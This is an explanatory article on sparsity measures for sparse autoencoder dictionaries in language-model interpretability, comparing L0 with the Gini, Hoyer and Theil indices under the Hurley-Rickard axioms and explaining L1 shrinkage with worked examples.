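# L0 and Alternative Measures of Sparsity for Sparse Dictionaries

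## What a sparse dictionary is and what L0 counts

A sparse dictionary is a set of learned directions that researchers use to rewrite a neural network's internal activations. For every token (a word or a piece of one), a layer of a language model produces an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that mean little individually. The dictionary replaces that list with a weighted sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise. Most such dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained for this purpose. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the number of directions in use on a token. Alternatives include the sum of the sizes of the weights, inequality indices of the kind economists apply to incomes, and the number of bits needed to transmit the weights. These measures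 do not always rank two dictionaries in the same order as L0.

### Superposition

In this literature, a feature is a concept or direction that the studied model itself is presumed to use. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation vector might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) derives from the pigeonhole principle that if a model has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. Real networks contain such neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

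This packing of more features than dimensions into one vector is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then restore them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented more than two, in directions that were no longer at right angles. Features represented this way interfere with each other, because one active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours. Rare features interfere less because they are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear step in the network can filter out the small interference that remains.

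Undoing superposition means recovering a long list of feature activations from a short vector. Algebra alone doesn't give a unique answer, because there are more unknowns than equations. Bricken and colleagues point out that the problem becomes solvable only because most of the activations are zero, a situation mathematicians study as compressed sensing. An SAE therefore needs sparsity to have any chance of finding the features, whether or not people can interpret them.

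### The encoder, the decoder and four activation functions

An SAE has one hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a code z, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

z = σ(Ux + b)

x̂ = Wz + c = c + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

U and W are matrices of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. Each entry zᵢ of the code is called a latent and is never negative. Its direction is the column wᵢ of the decoder matrix. The number of latents is the dictionary width, D, which is normally much larger than the number of entries in x. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models at widths from about 16,000 to about a million. A latent may not match a feature of the model, but many papers, especially older ones, call both "features".

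The function σ determines which latents end up at zero. It acts on the numbers Ux + b, the pre-activations, and four versions are in common use:

- ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves the others as they are. Bricken and colleagues used it.
- JumpReLU sets to zero every pre-activation below a positive threshold, with a separately learned threshold for each latent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, worked out how to train SAEs with it.
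- TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and zeroes the rest. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled this version up to 16 million latents.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pools a batch of n tokens and keeps the n × k largest values in the whole batch. Outside training, a single fixed threshold replaces the pooling.

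### L0, mean L0 and firing frequency

L0 is the number of non-zero entries in a code, that is, the number of latents with zᵢ > 0. An activation of 0.01 counts the same as an activation of 50, unless the researcher sets a cut-off above zero. Papers often write L0 as ‖z‖₀ and call it a norm, but it is not a true norm, because doubling a vector would double a true norm and does not change L0.

Mean L0 is the average of this count over many tokens, and it is nearly always what people mean by "the L0 of an SAE". It depends on the activation function. In a toy example with four latents and two tokens, the pre-activations are 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5 on the first token and 0.3, 0.2, −1.0 and −2.0 on the second.

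| Activation function | Active on token 1 | Active on token 2 | Mean L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 | 2.5 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.5 | 3.0, 1.2 | none | 1 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2 | 0.3, 0.2 | 2 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 |

In this two-token example, TopK and BatchTopK both have a mean L0 of 2, but TopK activates two latents on each token, while BatchTopK activates three on one token and one on the other.

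The firing frequency of a latent, which Bricken and colleagues call "feature density", is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. Activity can be recorded in a grid with a row for each token, a column for each latent, and a mark wherever a latent is active. Mean L0 is the average number of marks per row, and a latent's firing frequency is the fraction of cells marked in its column. Both are counts of marks divided by the number of tokens, so the firing frequencies of all the latents add up to mean L0. McDougall and colleagues rely on this when they treat a latent's frequency as its contribution to L0, averaged over a batch.

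*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) cites a public SAE for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 25,000 latents and a mean L0 of 65. Dividing the mean L0 by the number of latents gives an average firing frequency of 0.26%, or about one token in 385. Firing frequencies vary widely between latents. A latent is conventionally called dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and a latent at that threshold would add as much to this SAE's mean L0 as 38 average ones.

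### Why researchers settled on a count

Researchers want dictionaries that people can understand, but understanding is slow to measure. Bricken and colleagues first tried an information-based measure, under which the best dictionary would minimise the total information in the SAE and the data. They abandoned it because the total did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed to them. Some runs with hundreds of active latents per token but low reconstruction error scored better on this measure than much sparser ones. They instead used inspection and several proxies, including a plot of L0 against the language model's loss, which they describe as a "human-interpretable tradeoff".

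The argument for using L0 as a proxy for interpretability is that it approximates how much a person has to read. Someone who wants to know what GPT-2 represents at one token, using the SAE with a mean L0 of 65, has to look up about 65 latents, each with its own description and examples. Halving L0 would halve the reading. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, still states that only a small number of latents should be active on any input for the decomposition to stay interpretable.

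L0 also takes very little compute to measure, because the encoder already produces the code and only the non-zero entries need counting. Rajamanoharan and colleagues computed it over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, roughly two million tokens. Their human study of the same family of SAEs yielded 405 ratings, five for each of 81 SAEs. Their automated study covered 1,000 latents in each of 154 SAEs, but a language model had to write an explanation for every latent and then predict activations from it. Ayonrinde and colleagues add that such ratings are not differentiable, so training cannot optimise them directly.

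L0 gives the number of latents a person would have to read, but it does not measure interpretability, because a code with four active latents is no help if all four are unintelligible. McDougall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field had no consensus on a reliable metric for the quality of an SAE or its latents.

### A penalty in training, a measure afterwards

"Sparsity" in a paper on SAEs can refer to a term in the training loss or to a number that the researchers report once training is over. These are often different quantities. A typical loss is

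loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, S is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. Bricken and colleagues used the L1 norm for S, the sum of the absolute activations in the code, and then reported L0. Gao and colleagues trained their ReLU baselines the same way and evaluated them on L0 too.

The mismatch arises because gradient-based training needs a loss that changes when a parameter changes slightly, and L0, being a count, almost never does. If an activation falls from 4.0 to 3.9, L0 stays the same but L1 falls by 0.1, so L1 provides a gradient. L1 also pushes every activation towards zero, a side effect known as shrinkage.

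Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a way to put L0 itself in the loss. Raising a JumpReLU threshold slightly will almost certainly leave the same latents active on any single token, so the gradient with respect to the threshold is zero. But the average loss over all tokens does change, because some pre-activations that were just above the threshold now fall below it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of that average from the pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold. In these SAEs, L0 is both the penalty and the reported measure. McDougall and colleagues use a variant that penalises the squared distance between L0 and a chosen target, with targets between 10 and 150.

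TopK and BatchTopK need no sparsity penalty because their activation functions fix the number of active latents, for every token in TopK and on average over the batch in BatchTopK.

λ is therefore a poor guide to an SAE's sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues tuned JumpReLU SAEs to match TopK SAEs with 16, 32 and 64 active latents. On GPT-2 Small, the coefficients they needed were 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008; on Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google, they were 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001. Matching 16 active latents thus required a coefficient five times as large on Gemma 2 2B as on GPT-2 Small. L0 can also change after training. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and then swapping in TopK sometimes works better than reaching a similar L0 with a stronger penalty.

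### Reading a sparsity–reconstruction plot

An SAE with fewer active latents usually reconstructs the original vector less accurately. Researchers therefore compare two kinds of SAE by drawing a curve for each. They hold the dictionary width fixed, train several SAEs with different values of λ or k, and plot each as a point, with mean L0 on the horizontal axis and some measure of reconstruction on the vertical.

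When the vertical axis is an error, lower is better. Reading along a vertical line lets you compare SAEs with equal L0, and reading along a horizontal line shows how many active latents each kind needs for the same error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that JumpReLU SAEs match or beat TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, meaning that the JumpReLU curve is level with the TopK curve or slightly below it.

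A formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to TopK SAEs on OpenAI's GPT-4 predicts reconstruction error from width and k, on a scale where 1 is the error of always guessing the average activation. Along the curve for 131,072 latents, the predicted error falls from about 0.42 at k = 32 to 0.37 at k = 64 and 0.34 at k = 128, so each doubling of k reduces the error by less than the one before. With 1,048,576 latents, the error at k = 32 is about 0.36, so making the dictionary eight times wider helps slightly more than doubling the number of active latents. The width therefore has to stay fixed along a curve. Gao and colleagues call comparisons of error across widths unfair because a wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily.

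Papers differ in what they plot on the vertical axis, and the choice can change the conclusion. Many plot how much the language model's prediction loss rises when x̂ replaces x inside the model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with L0 targets of 80 and 160. The higher L0 made little difference to the share of variance explained, but it generally improved the model's predictions.

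Matching L0 exactly is hard for any SAE whose sparsity depends on λ, because a training run rarely produces the intended L0. Gao and colleagues interpolated between neighbouring runs to compare SAEs at an L0 of 128. Bussmann and colleagues criticise the looser practice of using whichever SAE has the closest L0, which they say has led to comparisons between SAEs of clearly different sparsity.

A better curve does not guarantee a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each its own latent, but would reveal no structure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and reject using these plots to judge SAEs, arguing that L0 can be too low.

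### Three codes to compare

Each point on such a plot is an average over millions of codes, and codes whose activations are distributed quite differently can have the same count. Three small examples illustrate this. Each is a code for one token from a dictionary of 16 latents, with activations that sum to 16.

| Code | Non-zero activations | Latents at zero | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
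| B | 13, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 10, 5.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 9 | 7 | 16 |

A and B have the same L0 and L1. C has the same L1 as the others but nearly twice as many active latents, so it is the least sparse by L0. In a training loss, an L1 penalty would add 16λ for each code, and an L0 penalty would add 4λ each for A and B and 7λ for C.

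## Six axioms for a sparsity measure, and whether dictionaries need them

L0 ranks codes A and B equal and C last, regardless of the sizes of their activations. But in B one latent carries 13/16 of the total activation, while in A no latent carries more than a quarter, so anyone who thinks of sparsity as concentration would consider B much sparser. One way to settle such a disagreement is to specify how a sparsity measure should respond to simple changes in a vector, then check which measures respond that way. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) tested fifteen measures from signal processing against six such criteria. Only the Gini index, a measure of inequality from economics, met them all.

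### The criteria and their origin in economics

Four of the criteria come from the economist Hugh Dalton, who in 1920 proposed principles for measuring income inequality. Rickard and Fallon added the other two in a 2004 paper on speech signals. In the analogy, a vector is a population and each entry is one person's wealth, so a sparse vector corresponds to an unequal society. In a code, each latent is a person and its activation is that person's wealth.

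S(c) is the sparsity of a vector c, and a higher value means a sparser vector. The entries of c are non-negative, and their order does not affect S(c).

| Criterion | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | S(…, cᵢ − α, …, cⱼ + α, …) < S(c) if cᵢ > cⱼ and 0 < α < (cᵢ − cⱼ)/2 | [0, 2, 3, 4] is less sparse than [0, 1, 3, 5] |
| Scaling | S(αc) = S(c) for every α > 0 | [0, 2, 6, 10] is as sparse as [0, 1, 3, 5] |
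| Rising Tide | S(c + α) < S(c) for every α > 0, unless all entries are equal | [1.5, 3.5, 5.5] is less sparse than [1, 3, 5] |
| Cloning | S(c, c) = S(c) | [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5] is as sparse as [0, 1, 3, 5] |
| Bill Gates | For each i there is a β > 0 such that S(…, cᵢ + β + α, …) > S(…, cᵢ + β, …) for every α > 0 | [0, 1, 3, 20] is sparser than [0, 1, 3, 5] |
| Babies | S(c, 0) > S(c) | [0, 0, 1, 3, 5] is sparser than [0, 1, 3, 5] |

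The limit on α in the Robin Hood axiom keeps the giver richer than the receiver. Rising Tide exempts vectors whose entries are all equal because adding the same amount to each entry only rescales the vector. Bill Gates includes β because raising a small entry at first makes the vector more even, as when the 1 in [0, 1, 3, 5] becomes 2. The axiom requires sparsity to rise only once that entry is already large.

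Dalton thought that multiplying every income by the same factor should reduce inequality, but later economists replaced this version of Scaling with invariance. Hurley and Rickard call Cloning "somewhat controversial" but defend it by arguing that, as you draw more values from one distribution, the measured sparsity should converge instead of drifting with the sample size.

### Three of the criteria imply the other three

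Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure with Robin Hood and Scaling also has Bill Gates. The proof runs Robin Hood backwards. If moving value from a larger entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity, reversing the move must raise it. For example, taking 62.5% of every entry in [0, 1, 3, 5] except the largest, and adding the total to the largest, gives the sparser vector [0, 0.375, 1.125, 7.5]. Multiplying this by 8/3, which doesn't change its sparsity under Scaling, gives [0, 1, 3, 20]. This vector is therefore sparser than the original, and differs from it only in its largest entry, which grew from 5 to 20.

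The same construction works for any amount of growth. If the entries sum to T and the largest grows by α, the fraction to take is α/(T + α), here 15/24. If the growing entry isn't the largest, adding a big enough β first makes it the largest.

Their other theorem derives Babies from Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning. For example, repeating the vector [1, 3] three times gives [1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3], which has the same sparsity by Cloning. We then split the last 1 equally between the other two 1s, and the last 3 equally between the other two 3s. The result, [1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 4.5, 0, 0], is sparser by Robin Hood, because each transfer moved value from an entry that ended up smaller to one that ended up larger. Multiplying by 2/3 leaves the sparsity unchanged and gives [1, 3, 1, 3, 0, 0], which has the same entries as two copies of [1, 3, 0]. So [1, 3, 0] is sparser than [1, 3].

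Rising Tide also follows, from Robin Hood and Scaling. Adding 0.5 to each entry of [1, 3, 5] gives [1.5, 3.5, 5.5]. Rescaling this to the original total of 9 gives [1.29, 3, 4.71], the same result as a single Robin Hood transfer of 0.29 from the 5 to the 1. In general, adding a constant and restoring the total moves every entry the same fraction of the way towards the mean, and a series of Robin Hood transfers can always do that.

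*Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) takes continuity, symmetry and its own versions of Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning as axioms, and derives Rising Tide, Bill Gates and Babies from them as lemmas. Anyone testing a new measure against the six criteria therefore has only three to check.

A code with a single active latent is a small exception to the Bill Gates axiom. Raising the 5 in [0, 0, 5] to 20 only rescales the vector, so any measure that satisfies Scaling has the same value before and after. The axiom can therefore hold only for vectors with at least two non-zero entries.

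### How the common measures fare

These are Hurley and Rickard's verdicts on nine of the fifteen measures. They flip the sign of measures such as L1 so that a higher value always means sparser.

| Measure | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Thresholded L0 | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| L1 norm | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
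| Lp quasi-norm | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| ℓ₂/ℓ₁ ratio | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Kurtosis | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Shannon entropy, H_S | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Hoyer | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gini | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

L0 fails the Robin Hood axiom because a transfer between two active latents leaves both active. Moving 3 from the latent at 13 in code B to each of the three latents at 1 produces code A. Every measure that satisfies Robin Hood must therefore rank B as sparser than A, but L0 is 4 for both. The L1 norm also fails, since a transfer leaves the total at 16.

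The "yes" for L0 under Babies depends on how the count is defined. Hurley and Rickard define L0 as the number of zeros, which increases when a zero is appended. Work on SAEs counts the non-zero entries, which an extra zero doesn't change. With its sign flipped, this count satisfies only Scaling. Pastor and colleagues divide the count by the length of the vector, which gives the fraction of the dictionary in use. That version satisfies Cloning and Babies, and they also count it as satisfying Robin Hood because they allow ties. The three versions therefore satisfy different axioms, although they all rank codes in the same order when the dictionary width is fixed.

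Hurley and Rickard also ran the fifteen measures on random data. In one test they drew longer and longer vectors from a Poisson distribution, and only kurtosis, Hoyer and Gini converged. In another they kept the length fixed and set each entry to 0 with probability p and to 1 otherwise. As p increased, every measure except H_S rose, though kurtosis barely moved until the vector was nearly all zeros. L0 and Gini always rank these fixed-length vectors the same way because their non-zero entries are all equal. They can rank two codes differently only if the non-zero activations are unequal or the dictionaries have different widths.

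### Gini and Hoyer on the three codes

To compute the Gini index, sort the activations from smallest to largest, so that c₍₁₎ is the smallest and c₍D₎ the largest. D is the number of entries, which for a code is the dictionary width. Then

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (c₍ₖ₎ / ‖c‖₁) · (D − k + ½) / D

where ‖c‖₁ is the L1 norm. Each activation enters as a share of the total, and the weight (D − k + ½)/D is largest for the smallest activations. Economists usually draw the index instead. They plot the share of total wealth held by the poorest 10%, 20% and so on, and Gini is twice the area between this curve and the straight line that perfect equality would give.

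In code A the four active latents occupy positions 13 to 16 of the sorted list. Their values of D − k + ½ are 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which sum to 8. Each active latent has a quarter of the total activation, so the sum in the formula is ¼ × 8/16 = 0.125, and G = 1 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.75. When all the active latents are equally strong, the formula reduces to G = 1 − L0/D.

The Hoyer measure compares two norms:

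Hoyer = (√D − ‖c‖₁/‖c‖₂) / (√D − 1)

Here ‖c‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. The ratio ‖c‖₁/‖c‖₂ is 1 when a single latent is active and √D when all D latents are equally active, so the measure runs from 0 for equal activations to 1 for a single active latent. For code A the ratio is 16/8 = 2, and the measure is (4 − 2)/3 = 0.667.

| Code | L0 | Gini | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|
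| A: 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| B: 13, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.891 | 0.927 |
| C: 10, 5.5, and five at 0.1 | 7 | 0.879 | 0.866 |

By both Gini and Hoyer, B is the sparsest code and A the least sparse. Code C, the least sparse by L0, is clearly sparser than A by these two measures. Five of C's seven active latents are at 0.1 and together hold only 3% of the activation, so they hardly affect a measure of concentration, but L0 counts them the same as the other two.

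### Other measures that pass

Gini's perfect score was a result about a list of fifteen, and the list left out an obvious candidate. The Theil index, another economist's measure of inequality, is

T = log D − H, with H = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ

where sᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation and H is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are all equal. Three checks are enough. Rescaling a code does not change the shares, so Scaling holds. A Robin Hood transfer evens out two shares and raises H, so T falls. Cloning a code adds log 2 to H and also to log D, and the two cancel. The Theil index therefore satisfies all six criteria. With logarithms to base 2 it gives code A 2.00, B 3.01 and C 2.82, the same order as Gini and Hoyer.

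*Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) appears to contradict this. Cao and colleagues examined the same formula under the name "negative entropy". They proved that it has Robin Hood, Scaling, Rising Tide, Cloning and Babies, but concluded that it lacks Bill Gates. Hurley and Rickard's theorem rules out that combination, and the error is in the last step of the proof. That step takes a vector of two entries, x₁ and x₂, and adds β to x₂. The measure's derivative with respect to β has the sign of log((x₂ + β)/x₁), which, as Cao and colleagues point out, is negative when x₂ + β is smaller than x₁. But Bill Gates only requires that sparsity keep rising beyond some β, and here it does once β exceeds x₁ − x₂.

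A whole family of measures built from norms passes as well. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, use what they call the PQ Index to decide how many weights to remove from a network:

I = 1 − D^(1/q − 1/p) · ‖c‖ₚ / ‖c‖_q

Each subscript is the power its norm uses. If p is at most 1 and q is above 1, a Robin Hood transfer never lowers the numerator and always lowers the denominator, so the index falls. The index satisfies Scaling because it uses a ratio of two norms, and Cloning because that ratio is multiplied by a power of D. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the 2009 journal version of Hurley and Rickard's paper already had a proof for this form, so Hurley and Rickard soon knew of alternatives to Gini.

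With p = 1 and q = 2, the PQ Index is the Hoyer measure multiplied by (√D − 1)/√D. Hoyer therefore fails only one axiom, Cloning, and does so because its scale is stretched to end at exactly 1. Cloning code A into a dictionary of 32 latents lowers its Hoyer score from 0.667 to 0.607, while its PQ Index stays at 0.5. Pastor and colleagues mark Gini as failing Cloning too, but only because they use a version that divides by D + 1 instead of D.

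The entropy H_S also satisfies Scaling under Hurley and Rickard's printed definition, although they report that it fails. Their counterexample is [0, 1, 3, 5] against [0, 2, 6, 10]. The definition first divides each squared entry by the sum of the squares, which cancels any common factor. Both vectors therefore become [0, 1/35, 9/35, 25/35] and get the same score.

H_S still fails because it rises as a vector becomes more even, the opposite of what the comparison requires. Changing its sign would not be enough, because it squares the activations. Moving 0.5 from the second entry of [10, 1.5, 0.5] to the third gives [10, 1, 1], which is more equal, yet the entropy of the squared shares falls from 0.123 to 0.110. The transfer reduces the sum of the two smaller squares, which gives the 10 a larger share of the total. The Theil index avoids this problem by using the activations without squaring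 them.

The other correction is that ℓ₂/ℓ₁ satisfies Rising Tide, which it supposedly fails. It satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling, which together imply Rising Tide. For example, adding 0.5 to each entry of [1, 3, 5] lowers the ratio from 0.657 to 0.637, as the criterion requires.

Later papers have mostly extended the list of criteria rather than disputing it. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (2016) keeps all six and adds three more: small changes in a vector should not change its sparsity dramatically, the order of its entries should not matter, and sparsity should be lowest for a vector of ones and highest for a vector with a single non-zero entry. L0 breaks the rule about small changes, since an activation that drops from 0.001 to 0 lowers the count by one.

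Satisfying the criteria doesn't guarantee that a measure is useful either. Cao and colleagues applied Gini and negative entropy to vibration recordings from a bearing that ran until it failed. Both measures fluctuated too much to track the wear steadily, and the researchers designed other indexes to track it.

### Which criteria suit a dictionary

If a sparsity measure is meant to approximate how much a person has to read, some of the criteria fit that purpose and others work against it.

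The scaling axiom suits dictionaries because the activations of an SAE have no natural unit. Doubling every activation and halving every decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so a measure that changed under this operation would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. L0, Gini, Hoyer and Theil all satisfy the axiom.

Cloning does not fit sparse dictionaries. Suppose one SAE has 16,000 latents and a mean L0 of 50, and another has 32,000 latents and a mean L0 of 100, with activations spread in the same proportions. Under Cloning, the two are equally sparse. But a reader of the second has twice as many latents to look up per token on average, so a measure of reading effort should violate Cloning, as L0 does.

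The sampling argument for Cloning is weak for dictionary latents. It depends on the entries being draws from some underlying distribution and on the number of draws being incidental. A dictionary's latents are not such draws, and the researcher chooses how many there are. The argument is stronger when these indexes are instead applied to the activations of one latent over a growing sample of tokens.

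Babies causes more trouble in practice. A dead latent, one that never fires, adds a zero to every code. Nobody ever has to read it. But adding m dead latents to a dictionary of width D changes the Gini index from G to

1 − (1 − G) · D/(D + m)

which is always higher. Sixteen dead latents raise code A from 0.750 to 0.875. With 21 of them A scores 0.892 and overtakes B at its original width, though A still has the same four active latents at the same strengths. Anyone ranking dictionaries by Gini could improve a score by padding.

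Gini also varies very little at realistic widths. In the public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and a mean L0 of 65, a token with 65 equally strong active latents would have a Gini index of 1 − 65/25,000 = 0.9974. Doubling the number of active latents to 130 would give a person twice as many to interpret, but would lower Gini only to 0.9948.

Holding the width fixed, as researchers do when they draw a sparsity–reconstruction curve, removes the problems with Cloning and Babies. Hurley and Rickard make a similar concession from the other side: when the number of entries is fixed, they see nothing to choose between Gini and Hoyer on their criteria. But three criteria still separate an inequality index from a count, even at a single width:

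- **Bill Gates.** If the largest activation in code B grows from 13 to 130, Gini rises from 0.891 to 0.932. The reader has the same four latents to look up.
- **Rising Tide.** If every latent in code A gains 0.1, Gini falls from 0.750 to 0.682. That is a modest change for a code in which all 16 latents are now active and the reading has quadrupled.
- **Robin Hood.** Turning B into A lowers Gini from 0.891 to 0.750 and again leaves four latents to read.

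Robin Hood is the most useful of the six axioms for interpretability. A person with time to look up only one latent would cover 81% of the total activation in code B and 25% in code A. If a latent's importance grows with its activation, an index that satisfies Robin Hood reflects how much a partial reading can recover, and L0 does not. This information is useful even though a weakly active latent might have a large effect on what the model does next.

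Pastor and colleagues describe the underlying difference as one between relative and absolute measures. The vectors [1, 0] and [1, 1, 0, 0] both need half of their entries for an exact description, so a relative measure treats them alike, while an absolute measure gives the second twice as much content. In their framework, entropy is absolute because adding an impossible event does not change it and increasing the number of equally likely events raises it. A measure of reading effort needs both properties. Removing the log D term from the Theil index leaves only the entropy H, which has them. For code A, the exponential of H is 4, the number of active latents.

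Graph theorists have run into the same split. They judge sparsity by counting, and call a graph sparse if it has few of its possible connections. *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (Goswami, Murthy and Das, 2016) considers a ring of 1,000 nodes, each joined to its two neighbours. The ring is extremely sparse, with 1,000 of a possible 499,500 connections, but its Gini index is zero because every node has the same number of connections. The paper modifies the index by measuring each node's connections against the total possible in the graph instead of the actual total, which gives the ring a score of 0.998. The modified index fails Cloning, because the possible total grows faster than the number of nodes. It also fails Scaling as long as the possible total stays fixed.

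An SAE can produce an all-zero code, which an inequality index cannot score. In the earlier two-token example, JumpReLU left no latent active on the second token. L0 is 0 for that code, but Gini, Hoyer and Theil all divide by a total that is zero. Diao and colleagues observe that an all-zero vector is sparse if judged by its number of important entries, but dense if judged by how its energy is distributed. Anyone who averages Gini over tokens has to decide how to handle these codes, and the six criteria don't help with that decision.

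The criteria describe inequality among a vector's entries, which is different from a count of the non-zero ones. For example, *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025) applies them to fairness. It builds a vector with one entry for each demographic group, such as the rate at which a model gives that group a certain outcome, and scores it with Gini or the PQ Index. The sparser the vector, the less fair the model. All six criteria make sense for this purpose, but the number of non-zero entries is irrelevant, since a model that treats every group alike normally produces a vector with no zeros.

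Inside language models, an inequality index is most useful for vectors whose entries are rarely exactly zero, because L0 would be about the same for every input. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied vectors of this kind, the final hidden states of language models, before any dictionary is applied. These vectors have the same number of entries for every input to a given model, so Hoyer's failure on Cloning doesn't affect the comparison. On 500 mathematics problems graded into five levels of difficulty, the Hoyer score of Qwen2.5-7B's final hidden state rose with difficulty, with a correlation above 0.89.

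## The L1 norm and Lp quasi-norms

Inequality indices measure the sparsity of a finished code, whereas most early SAEs for language models used an L1 penalty in the training loss to make codes sparse. L0 could not replace L1 in the loss because it provides no gradient for training. Searching for the sparsest code without gradients is also difficult, because finding the fewest latents in a fixed dictionary that reconstruct a vector is NP-hard. The running time of every known general method can therefore grow very rapidly with the size of the dictionary. For example, there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to choose 65 latents from the 25,000 in the public GPT-2 SAE.

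### The convex stand-in for a count

L1 is the closest convex substitute for L0. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason SAEs use L1. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. For a single activation between 0 and 1, L0 is 0 at zero and 1 everywhere else. Any convex function that never exceeds L0 on this range must lie on or below the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The height of that line equals the activation, which is its L1 norm.

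With a fixed decoder, squared error plus an L1 penalty is convex in the code, so any local minimum is a global minimum. Statisticians call this problem the lasso. An SAE also learns the decoder, so it loses this guarantee, but the L1 penalty still provides a constant gradient for every active latent.

L1 was not always the default penalty for sparse autoencoders. *Representation Learning*, a 2012 review, called it the most natural choice because researchers already used it in sparse coding, an older way of finding sparse codes. Yet the review reported that only a few papers on sparse autoencoders had used it. Others used log(1 + a²), where a is the activation, or pushed each unit's average output towards a small target such as 0.05.

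An L1 penalty also implies an assumption about how activations are distributed. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) derives the SAE loss by finding the most probable code given an activation vector and a prior over codes. The L1 penalty follows from an exponential prior on the code's total activation and a uniform prior on how the latents divide that total. Under these priors, a total of 16 is as likely to be divided into the four 4s of code A as into the lopsided split of code B. A prior that favours uneven splits adds a logarithmic term to the loss.

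### Shrinkage

The cost of using L1 appears in the simplest possible case, a single latent that has to reconstruct a single number x. Training picks the activation a that minimises

(x − a)² + λa

The derivative with respect to a is −2(x − a) + λ. Setting it to zero gives a = x − λ/2, or a = 0 if x is below λ/2. With λ = 1, an input of 4 becomes 3.5, an input of 1.2 becomes 0.7, and an input of 0.4 becomes 0. Every nonzero activation is too small by λ/2, so weak ones lose a larger share of their value.

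An L0 penalty would instead add λ to the loss whenever the latent is on, whatever its activation, so the best choice is a = x when x² is greater than λ, and zero otherwise. Unlike L1, L0 can therefore remove weak activations without shrinking the others.

In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived this effect and then looked for it in SAEs trained on Pythia-70m, a small open language model. Their training loss divides the squared error by 512, the number of entries in the activation vector. With an L1 coefficient of 0.002, each feature activation is therefore predicted to shrink by 512 × 0.002 / 2, or about 0.51. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the length of the original vectors. In the last layer, they averaged 99.5%.

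They then froze the encoder, gave each latent an adjustable scale, and retrained the decoder without a sparsity penalty. The reconstruction error fell by 9%, and the damage to the language model's predictions, measured by perplexity, fell by 24%. L0 stayed the same because the frozen encoder still determined which latents were active. When they retrained the encoder, the codes became much less sparse.

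How often a feature occurs cancels out of the derivation. But contrary to one of their predictions, the latents that fired often grew the most after retraining, even among latents of similar strength. The one-dimensional account therefore explains why shrinkage happens but not which latents it affects most.

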